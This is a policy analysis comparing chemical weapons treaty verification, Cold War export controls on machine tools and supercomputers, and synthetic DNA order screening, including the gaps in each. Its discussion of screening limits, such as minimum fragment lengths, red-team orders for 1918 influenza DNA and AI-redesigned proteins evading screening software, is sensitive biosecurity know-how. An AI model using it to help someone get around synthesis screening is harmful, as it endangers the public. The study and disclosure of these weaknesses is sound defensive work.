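Under the ban, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes or keeps it to poison people. Monitoring requires a more definite test than purpose, so the treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria, which weigh a chemical's danger against its civilian use, and states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. Schedule 1 covers agents with little or no peaceful use and the precursors used in the last step of making them. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant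 risk, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals also have a role in weapons, but industry may make them in bulk.

Companies report to their own governments, which send declarations to the OPCW. The duty to report depends on yearly quantities.

| Category | Example | Plant must report above | OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost any amount | Any declared facility |
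| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A plant must declare thiodiglycol above 1 tonne a year and is subject to inspection above 10 tonnes. Van Anraat sold Iraq more than a hundred times the inspection threshold. The Schedule 2 rules apply to plants that consume a chemical as well as those that produce it, so they would cover an ink factory that used thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 plants report only what they produce, according to the UK government's guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The last category, other chemical production facilities, exists because a versatile plant that has never handled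 a scheduled chemical might still be able to make one.

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out how the OPCW inspects Schedule 2 plants. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors then have up to 96 hours to compare the plant's records with its declaration, follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reaction vessels, examine its waste handling, and take samples to test for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They check that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals and that no Schedule 2 chemicals have gone missing. The method resembles the IAEA's accounting for uranium, although the quantities are much larger and the tolerances looser.

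Trade rules add pressure on countries outside the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with them, and may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a government assurance about their use. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, though Israel has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

### How much the inspectors see

IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, counted 5,382 declared industrial sites in 80 countries. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports 4,891 industry inspections between 1997 and August 2025, or about 170 a year. The OPCW planned 241 a year before the pandemic and 200 in each of 2024 and 2025. At 200 a year, inspectors would need about 27 years to visit every site on the 2013 list once. However, they return more often to the plants that pose the greatest risk,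 and many declared sites are too small to qualify for inspection. The UK government (2016) describes the visits to companies as a way to build confidence among members and deter cheating, which are reasonable aims for inspections at this rate.

The system also depends on governments to submit their declarations. For 2024, 90 members declared relevant industrial activity, and 21 of them missed the deadline, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

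Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a member suspects a secret plant, the treaty lets it demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though on paper this is a stronger power than the IAEA has under its basic agreements. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

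### The destruction of the declared stockpiles

The United States destroyed the last chemical munition in its declared stockpile on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. No other country still had a declared stockpile, and OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention at 72,304 tonnes. Fourteen member countries had also declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons. They demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a class of weapon under inspection.

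The figures cover only what governments chose to declare. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) noted that Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria were suspected of hiding stocks. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Novichoks were not on any of the treaty's schedules at the time, and its members added them in 2019.

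### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious sect whose members included trained chemists. It set up companies to buy chemicals and equipment, and built a plant near Mount Fuji that was supposed to make about 70 tonnes of sarin. The plant leaked and broke down, and never worked at that scale. The sect did make smaller batches, and killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 it released a few litres of impure sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and sending over 5,000 to hospital.

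Japan was a founding member of the Australia Group, but the sect bought its chemicals inside Japan, where export controls did not apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and its inspections would probably not have helped much if it had been, because a front company that files no declaration does not appear on the inspectors' list. Members must report almost any amount of sarin, but a secret producer would report nothing. Plants have to declare most sarin precursors only at a tonne or more, far above the amount needed to make a few litres. The 70-tonne plan was a better target for controls, since it required purchases on an industrial scale. Neighbours had complained of fumes, and police had found chemical traces of sarin in soil near the site months before the subway attack.

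Against groups like this, the treaty relies on national police and law. It requires every member to make the acts it prohibits a crime at home. According to OPCW (2026), 131 of the 193 members have legislation covering all the basic measures. The organisation has also been drafting "know your customer" guidelines to help small chemical companies recognise suspicious orders.

### Chlorine in Syria

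Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States had threatened to bomb Syrian forces in response to the attack. An international mission removed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that all the declared material was gone.

Syrian forces had begun dropping chlorine from helicopters by 2014. Chlorine was the first gas to kill on a large scale in the First World War, but it is not on any schedule because industry uses it so widely, including to disinfect water and make plastics. The world produces tens of millions of tonnes a year, and a reporting threshold low enough to catch a few missing cylinders would also cover waterworks in every country. Using chlorine as a weapon is still illegal, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, but inspectors had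 no figures that would have shown a diversion and could only investigate after an attack. In 2023 they concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

The accounting failed for sarin as well. Syrian forces used it again in 2017, and the OPCW was never able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, despite asking the government about the gaps for more than eleven years. In April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council prevented stronger action, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The search became easier after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, because the new government let inspectors in. But when a team went to a site near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told the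 team that the cylinders had gone, reportedly to a scrapyard.

Declarations and inspections work best against large-scale production. An army fighting a war with mustard gas or sarin needs a large plant and hundreds of tonnes of unusual chemicals, which a country with an open chemical industry would find hard to hide for long. These controls work less well against terrorists, who need far less material, and against a government willing to use chlorine, which it can get from ordinary commerce.

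### The norm and the weapons' limited military value

The stockpiles might have shrunk without any control over precursors. The United States Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's ageing chemical weapons in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production, seven years before the convention took effect. Modern armies saw less use for the weapons by then, because masks and suits protect trained soldiers but slow down both sides, wind can carry gas the wrong way, and explosives are more predictable. Gas caused over a million casualties in the First World War, but only about 1% of the war's military deaths.

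Low military value cannot be the whole explanation, because the weapons work well against people without protection. Iraq used them on poorly equipped Iranian soldiers and on Kurdish villagers, and Syria used them on besieged towns. Yet most governments that have fought such enemies since the Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925 have not used it. The norm is a plausible reason. Syria's persistent denials suggest that even a government that broke the norm thought admitting it would be damaging. But the norm did little to protect Iran in the 1980s, when major powers did not want Iraq to lose the war and Iraq faced few penalties for its gas attacks.

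Declining military interest and the norm against chemical weapons probably did more to disarm the largest possessors than precursor controls, which could not have stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from supplying themselves. Inspections made it easier for each country to disarm because it could see that the others were doing the same. Precursor controls mattered more for countries that had to import, such as Iraq. They came too late to prevent Iraq from building a large arsenal, but they made precursors harder to buy and pushed it towards making its own. As chemical industries have grown outside the Australia Group, fewer countries depend on its members for supplies.

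### Rating on the six properties

The ratings separate military production from the smaller-scale uses that the inspections miss.

| Property | Large military production | Small batches and common chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Medium: agents need precursors, but there is often a choice | Low: chlorine is ready to use |
| Detectable | Medium: the plants are large but resemble pesticide factories | Low |
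| Excludable | Medium for importers, low for countries with a full chemical industry | Low |
| Measurable | High at declared plants, low elsewhere | Low: small precursor purchases fall below the thresholds, and chlorine is on no schedule |
| Concentrated | Low: thousands of plants in some 80 countries | Low |
| Separable | High for finished agents, medium or low for precursors | Low for chlorine, high for sarin |

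## Machine tools and supercomputers: Western export controls in and after the Cold War

Decades before the Australia Group existed, the United States and its allies used export licences to keep advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. Many of these goods were dual-use. The same milling machine can cut a propeller for a tanker or a submarine, and the same supercomputer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. The allies wanted to keep the Soviet armed forces some years behind their own, and did not expect to deny them any particular weapon permanently. By the early 1990s, officials were measuring computers' performance and requiring a licence above a set level, an approach that American rules for AI chips still use.

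### CoCom and its veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was set up in 1949 and met in Paris. It was informal, with no founding treaty. By 1987 it had 16 members: Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing law.

Every CoCom member had to agree before an item could be added to or removed from the lists, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the bloc as an exception. The United States usually wanted the strictest controls, and the veto let it stop a French or Japanese sale that the seller's own government supported. This prevented buyers from shopping around, as Iraq did for its precursors. But CoCom had no inspectors and could not punish anyone, so it relied on each government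 to check what its companies were actually shipping.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

A submarine's propeller is noisy partly because its blades create bubbles that collapse. Blades with carefully shaped curves create fewer bubbles, which makes the submarine harder to hear. To cut such blades, a factory needs a large computer-controlled milling machine that can make several movements at once. CoCom's rules barred members from selling these machines to the Soviet Union.

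In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, arranged to supply Soviet buyers with four machine tools for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, each machine controlled nine movements at once, stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers about nine metres across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the numerical controllers, the computers that steer the cutting heads. Tech Monitor reported that the Soviet buyers had insisted on Kongsberg's controls.

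Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model to a civilian plant connected with electric power. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, which had two installed by December 1983. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* describes eight machines in two shipments, all of which the company passed off as simple devices for boring holes.

The sale came to light through an insider rather than an inspection. In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom about it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denials, and acted only in 1987, after American pressure and supporting evidence from Norway. Lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate then found that Toshiba Machine's head office had knowingly authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A Tokyo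 court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for parts and software supplied later. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines themselves had already expired, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains.

Norwegian police found that the leak was much wider. Between 1974 and 1984, a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries (the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*). The police suspected Toshiba Machine and companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of re-exporting the equipment. Of the governments concerned, only West Germany's had cooperated with the inquiry, and officials at Norway's own trade ministry had destroyed many of the documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed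 by Norway*.

How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still unclear. In September 1987 President Reagan called the diversion a graphic example of damage to the allies' security (Reagan Library, 1987). Some members of Congress thought restoring the American lead in submarine detection would cost tens of billions of dollars. Toshiba answered that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but the Norwegian findings make the claim plausible. The larger estimates of harm are also doubtful because Western navies had noticed quieter Soviet submarines by the late 1970s, years before the Leningrad machines were running, and because the propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise. The machines probably made good propellers quicker and cheaper to produce, but the Soviet Union probably already had some ability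 to make them.

### Soviet copies of IBM computers

Soviet engineers designed capable computers of their own in the 1950s and 1960s, but the models could not run each other's programs and had little software. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers compatible with the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. It did so mainly because a large body of software already existed for IBM machines. The Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe shared the work.

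The first copies went into production in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. By then IBM was selling the next generation, the System/370, and the bloc's versions of it appeared in the late 1970s. Copying made some delay unavoidable, because engineers could not start copying a machine until IBM had released it.

The lag was longer for the most powerful computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the American government, identifies the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s as the most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production. Its ten processors reached 94 million calculations a second. The Cray-1, an American supercomputer from 1976, had a theoretical peak of 160 million.

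Goodman and colleagues think computer controls worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because the Soviet bloc rarely obtained and used a Western supercomputer in secret. The Soviet lag in computing does not prove this by itself, since the Soviet Union also had a weak chip industry, a planned economy that gave factories little reason to improve their products, and a policy of copying that discouraged original design. The controls also changed over time. In the 1970s the Ford administration let the American company Control Data sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and later administrations cancelled similar sales for political reasons. Export controls probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway, but nobody can say by how many years.

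### How officials measured a supercomputer

In the early 1980s almost every supercomputer came from the United States, and then Japanese companies entered the market. The US and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer sales. For seven years they simply kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. A foreign buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could use the computer, and software that recorded its activity.

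A list of named machines became impractical as the number of models grew, so in 1991 the two countries switched to a performance figure. They used a formula that CoCom had adopted the year before, which gave a result in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For a single calculating unit, the core of the formula was

$$\text{MTOPS} = R\left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{L}{96}\right)$$

where *R* is the number of operations in millions per second and *L* is the word length, the number of binary digits in each number the unit works on. A unit that handled 64-bit numbers got full credit, and one that handled 32-bit numbers got two thirds. Further rules combined the scores of several units. (Total processing performance, the measure in today's AI chip rules, also adjusts speed for the length of the numbers.) The result came from a machine's specifications and took no account of how well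 it ran any real program.

The table shows the level above which an American exporter needed a licence to sell to countries such as China, Russia and India. It draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), written for the United States Congress, and on Goodman and colleagues.

| Date of change | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 195 MTOPS |
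| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new formula |

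The supercomputer threshold rose 974-fold in about ten years, and much of the pressure to raise it came from ordinary commercial products. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee complained that its desktop workstations now counted as supercomputers. By 2002 a single Itanium, a processor that Intel made for business servers, scored 6,500 MTOPS, 33 times the 1992 threshold.

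Manufacturers also began to put many such processors in one machine. Before this, supercomputers had used processors designed specially for them. By 1995 nearly all large parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors, used chips developed for workstations. Processors cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the workstation and personal computer markets were big enough to earn that back.

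Users could also build a powerful system by connecting separate computers into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues point out that a cluster is only as controllable as its most controllable part. A cluster assembled from ordinary workstations, standard network cables and free software from the internet has no part that an exporter could usefully withhold.

### When a computer stops being controllable

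The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned *Building on the Basics* because they needed a less arbitrary way to set the threshold. Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for a useful control: some important military tasks must need a very powerful computer, some hostile countries must be able to carry out those tasks, and the computers must have features that make control possible.

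To judge the third condition, they listed what makes a computer hard to keep track of.

- Size: a large machine may need liquid cooling and a special room, while a small one can go almost anywhere.
- Price: a basic model that costs less than about half a million dollars is within the budget of many university and company departments, so it has a much larger market.
- Numbers sold: a manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
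- Upgradeability: a buyer may be able to turn a small, unrestricted machine into a large one by adding processor boards.
- Sales channels: a company that sells through dealers often doesn't know who the final customer is.
- Age: owners resell machines after a few years, and the manufacturer may lose sight of them.

Upgrades were a particular problem because a buyer with enough money could legally purchase a small machine and add processors later. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. The manufacturer's engineers had upgraded and maintained older supercomputers, so they saw what the customer had, but the new machines could run for years without a visit from the manufacturer.

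Goodman and colleagues then looked for the most powerful computers that were already uncontrollable by these standards, and for mid-1995 they chose the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the comparable Cray CS6400. The makers believed they knew where nearly all of these computers were, but not how many processors each one now contained. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once many were in use and a second-hand market had developed. This let them forecast two years ahead from products already on sale. They put the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable computer at about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

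A country of concern might also build its own machines, so the lowest sensible threshold for export controls was the performance of the best uncontrollable Western computer or the best local one, whichever was higher. By 1992 India had built a supercomputer from 64 commercially available processors, partly because it resented the conditions attached to an imported Cray. Russian and Chinese engineers were also combining Western chips. By 1995, however, the Western machines on open sale were faster than nearly all of these, so they determined the lowest sensible threshold.

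The researchers based the upper limit on military needs. They asked engineers and programme managers what was the smallest computer that would do their job, and supplemented the answers with Defense Department records on about 700 applications. Most of the work needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and it was too late to control the computing power for designing a basic nuclear weapon. But one group of tasks, including the development of acoustic sensors and radar processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore give up little of military value that could still be controlled.

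The two-year figure was a judgement, and the researchers acknowledged that some models might become uncontrollable after only one year, which would make a threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 increasingly obsolete in 1996. They had only about three months for the project. They also left clusters out of the calculation, because ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated machine. A cluster could do well on problems that divided into independent parts, such as image analysis, but did poorly when its processors had to exchange results constantly, as in weather prediction. Seven years later the American government was still divided over clusters. The State Department thought they had made control ineffective, while a Defense Department analysis concluded that they could not match a single powerful computer.

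### How the forecasts held up

The government set the threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS, the highest level that gave up little, but did not follow the advice to review it every year. The researchers forecast that computers of 7,600 MTOPS would be uncontrollable in 1997, yet the civilian threshold stayed at 7,000 until after July 1999. The military threshold of 2,000 MTOPS was too low from the start, because a military buyer could get a faster machine through a dealer.

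In 1997 Congress made the system slower to adjust. Exporters now had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia, and needed a licence if any of four departments objected. The president could raise the notification level, but the change took effect only six months after he reported it to Congress. President Clinton announced a new level of 6,500 in July 1999. A month later, before that level took effect, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple used this in a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding the machine.

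The G4's score came largely from a unit that performed several calculations on 32-bit numbers at once. The unit was useful for editing pictures and sound, but much scientific and weapons work needs 64-bit numbers. The MTOPS formula gave two-thirds credit for 32-bit calculations, so it made the G4 look closer to a scientific supercomputer than it was.

By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules. The prediction that the uncontrollable level would pass 16,000 by the end of the decade also looks reasonable, since the government raised the civilian threshold to 20,000 in early 2000. The increase is weak confirmation, though, because officials used similar reasoning and were under industry pressure.

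After that the threshold rose faster than the market. The government justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only one of the ten was making such a machine, and that several others had no plans to because there was little software or demand for it. It also found that officials had relied on what the industry told them and had hardly examined the military uses. Under the two-year assumption of 1995, a server that had just gone on sale would have stayed controllable until about 2004.

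The formula itself lasted until 2006. Its replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which removed the credit for shorter ones. It also weights vector processors, which are designed for long rows of similar calculations, at 0.9 and all others at 0.3. The new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed 2.5 trillion calculations a second on ordinary processors (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75) but only about 0.83 trillion on vector ones. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the aim was to concentrate control on specially ordered machines, such as vector systems and clusters with proprietary connections. These machines still had few makers and buyers.

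### What the controls gained and what they cost

Supporters of the controls could argue that evading them had drawbacks. A smuggled supercomputer came without training or maintenance, and its owner risked discovery. Discovery had consequences in two cases from the 1990s. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and after two years of negotiation agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. A Chinese military institute in Changsha got a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor in 1997, and it went back to the United States that November. But the United States struggled to check on machines even when it had approved the sale. China allowed no visits before 1998, and by January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue.

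Critics thought the controls mainly took business away from American companies. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* quotes a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole control system, of which supercomputers were a small part. In 2004 the United States sold China only $780 million of computers and components, about 3 percent of American exports of such goods, and exporters applied for licences to sell just $35 million of computer equipment and software there. These figures do not show what companies would have sold without controls, and by then the threshold was so high that few machines needed a licence.

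CoCom dissolved in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group, replaced it two years later. Its members share lists of controlled goods but cannot veto each other's exports, and one member may make a sale that another has refused.

The case that the controls delayed their targets is fairly good for the 1980s, when two countries made a few dozen very large machines a year and their engineers maintained them. It is much weaker for the late 1990s, when most military users could do their computing on machines that were easy to buy. By then the controls still hindered a few demanding tasks and gave some information about who was buying the largest systems.

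### Rating on the six properties

| Property | Propeller milling machines, 1980s | Supercomputers, mid-1980s | Powerful computers, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Medium: they helped, but submarines were already getting quieter | High for a limited set of military tasks | Low for most military tasks, high for a few |
| Detectable | Medium: they were huge, but false papers hid what they could do | High: makers installed and serviced them | Low: users could upgrade or cluster them unseen |
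| Excludable | Medium: one willing seller was enough | High while the United States and Japan agreed | Low |
| Measurable | Medium: inspectors could count axes if they saw the real machine | High: there were few models to compare | Medium: one score ignored memory and connections |
| Concentrated | Medium: several countries made them | High: two countries | Low for complete machines, high for processors |
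| Separable | Medium: civilian shipyards used them too | High: few ordinary users needed one | Low: they used the same chips as office computers |

Supercomputers first lost their separability from ordinary computers. American companies and their licensees still designed nearly all the important processors in 1995, so the industry might have been concentrated enough for governments to control the chips. But the same chips went into workstations and personal computers worldwide, and a government could not have withheld them from weapons laboratories without cutting off millions of ordinary customers.

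## Synthetic DNA: screening at the companies that make it

DNA stores genetic instructions in a sequence of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. A biologist who needs a particular piece of DNA, for a vaccine or an experiment, usually sends the sequence to a specialised company, which makes the DNA and ships it. The company can check the order before filling it, a practice called synthesis screening. The control point is the service of joining nucleotides in a chosen sequence. Controlling the raw materials would achieve little, because harmless and dangerous DNA are made of the same four nucleotides.

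A DNA company knows more about a sale than a supplier of chemical precursors does, because the order gives the exact sequence the customer wants. Like a cloud company renting out AI chips, it also deals with its customers at every purchase, so it can apply a new rule to the next order. But it cannot recall DNA it has already shipped, and a customer it refuses can try another company.

### Why governments cannot withhold the genomes

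In 1981 two American scientists worked out the genetic sequence of poliovirus. In 2002 researchers at the State University of New York used sequence data and commercially supplied DNA to make live poliovirus without any virus to start from. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey say in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) that the result surprised few specialists but changed the policy debate. One of the researchers said he had meant the work as a warning.

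Sequences for many dangerous viruses are freely available online, as DiEuliis (2017) notes in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*. Scientists publish them because other laboratories need them to develop tests and vaccines, and no government could now collect all the copies. In 2006 an American advisory board therefore recommended concentrating on the step where a digital sequence becomes physical DNA.

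Not every biological weapon requires ordering synthetic DNA. Epstein and colleagues note that there are many other ways to obtain a pathogen, and that buying short pieces of DNA is only the start of a complicated process of building one. Screening therefore makes one route harder, mainly for people who have the laboratory skills but no access to the pathogen.

### How a company screens an order

Software first compares the order with the sequences of listed pathogens and toxins. Under the 2024 US framework, it had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (positions 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on). The software could compare either the DNA or the protein it encodes, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

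Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a sequence that resembles a pathogen's DNA is not necessarily dangerous. The framework counted a stretch of DNA as a "sequence of concern" if its best match among known sequences came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

The minimum length for screening is a compromise, because screening shorter pieces produces more false alarms. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a fragment of the smallpox genome, 78 nucleotide pairs out of about 185,000. He had chosen it with scientists' help to be as harmless as possible. At the time, companies reportedly did not screen pieces under 100 nucleotides. The newest American policy sets the minimum at 50.

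If the software finds a match, a specialist examines what the sequence does and judges whether the match is meaningful. The company then checks who the customer is, where they work and why they want the DNA. It can fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

This process can find only what the list covers. In a 2017 study, researchers used legally purchased DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. The companies did not flag the orders because they checked only for sequences that overlapped with regulated pathogens or toxins, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

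### From voluntary screening to funding rules

Blue Heron, an American DNA company, was testing screening software soon after the anthrax letters of 2001. Other companies followed, partly to persuade the government to regulate sensibly. They had reason to worry about badly drafted laws. A 2004 statute made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and it defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine.

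In 2009 the industry argued over whether screening needed human review. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list that they would keep updating. This check would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen both sequences and customers.

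In 2010 HHS issued the American government's first guidance, the voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. A 2023 revision extended it to RNA, single-stranded DNA, resellers and the makers of synthesis machines. In 2024 still no country legally required screening, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

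The 2024 framework relied on conditions attached to research funding rather than a direct legal duty. Scientists with federal funding would have to buy from companies that screened, at first for stretches of 200 nucleotides and from October 2026 for stretches of 50. In May 2025, days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

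The new policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. The earlier framework mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST is supposed to test them, but its duties depend on whether it gets the money.

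Several biosecurity specialists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said the policy would make misuse harder, but thought the 50-nucleotide minimum still left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States.

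The table draws on NTI and on Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Before Congress | S. 3741 would cover all gene synthesis providers selling to American customers |
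| EU Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue |
| UK guidance | Published October 2024, voluntary | Suppliers and customers |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers as well as public ones |

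### Two tests of the system

In 2023 Esvelt and two MIT colleagues, Rey Edison and Shay Toner, tested whether companies would sell fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. With the FBI's approval, they placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six shipped DNA.

The 36 companies may have had screening, because the researchers were deliberately trying to get past it. The researchers also ordered fragments rather than a whole virus, and some suppliers may have thought a biosecurity organisation was a respectable customer. But the 1918 virus is on the American list of regulated pathogens, and a buyer without a laboratory had no obvious use for its DNA, so a customer check should have raised questions in at least some of these cases.

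A Microsoft-led team that included Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz tested four screening programs in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used AI design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, changing each protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure, which is a rough guide to whether it would still work. They then ran the DNA sequences for these designs through the programs. All four recognised the natural proteins well, but their results on the altered versions ranged from good to poor, and one missed most of them.

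Developers repaired their software before the study appeared, and the repaired programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that someone has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them.

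Better matching may not be enough for long. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, who include scientists from two large DNA suppliers, return to the problem in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, regardless of what it resembles. This might be feasible because a working protein must meet physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. The proposal would start with toxins, the easiest target, and address the more complex ways microbes cause disease later.

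### Suppliers that do not screen

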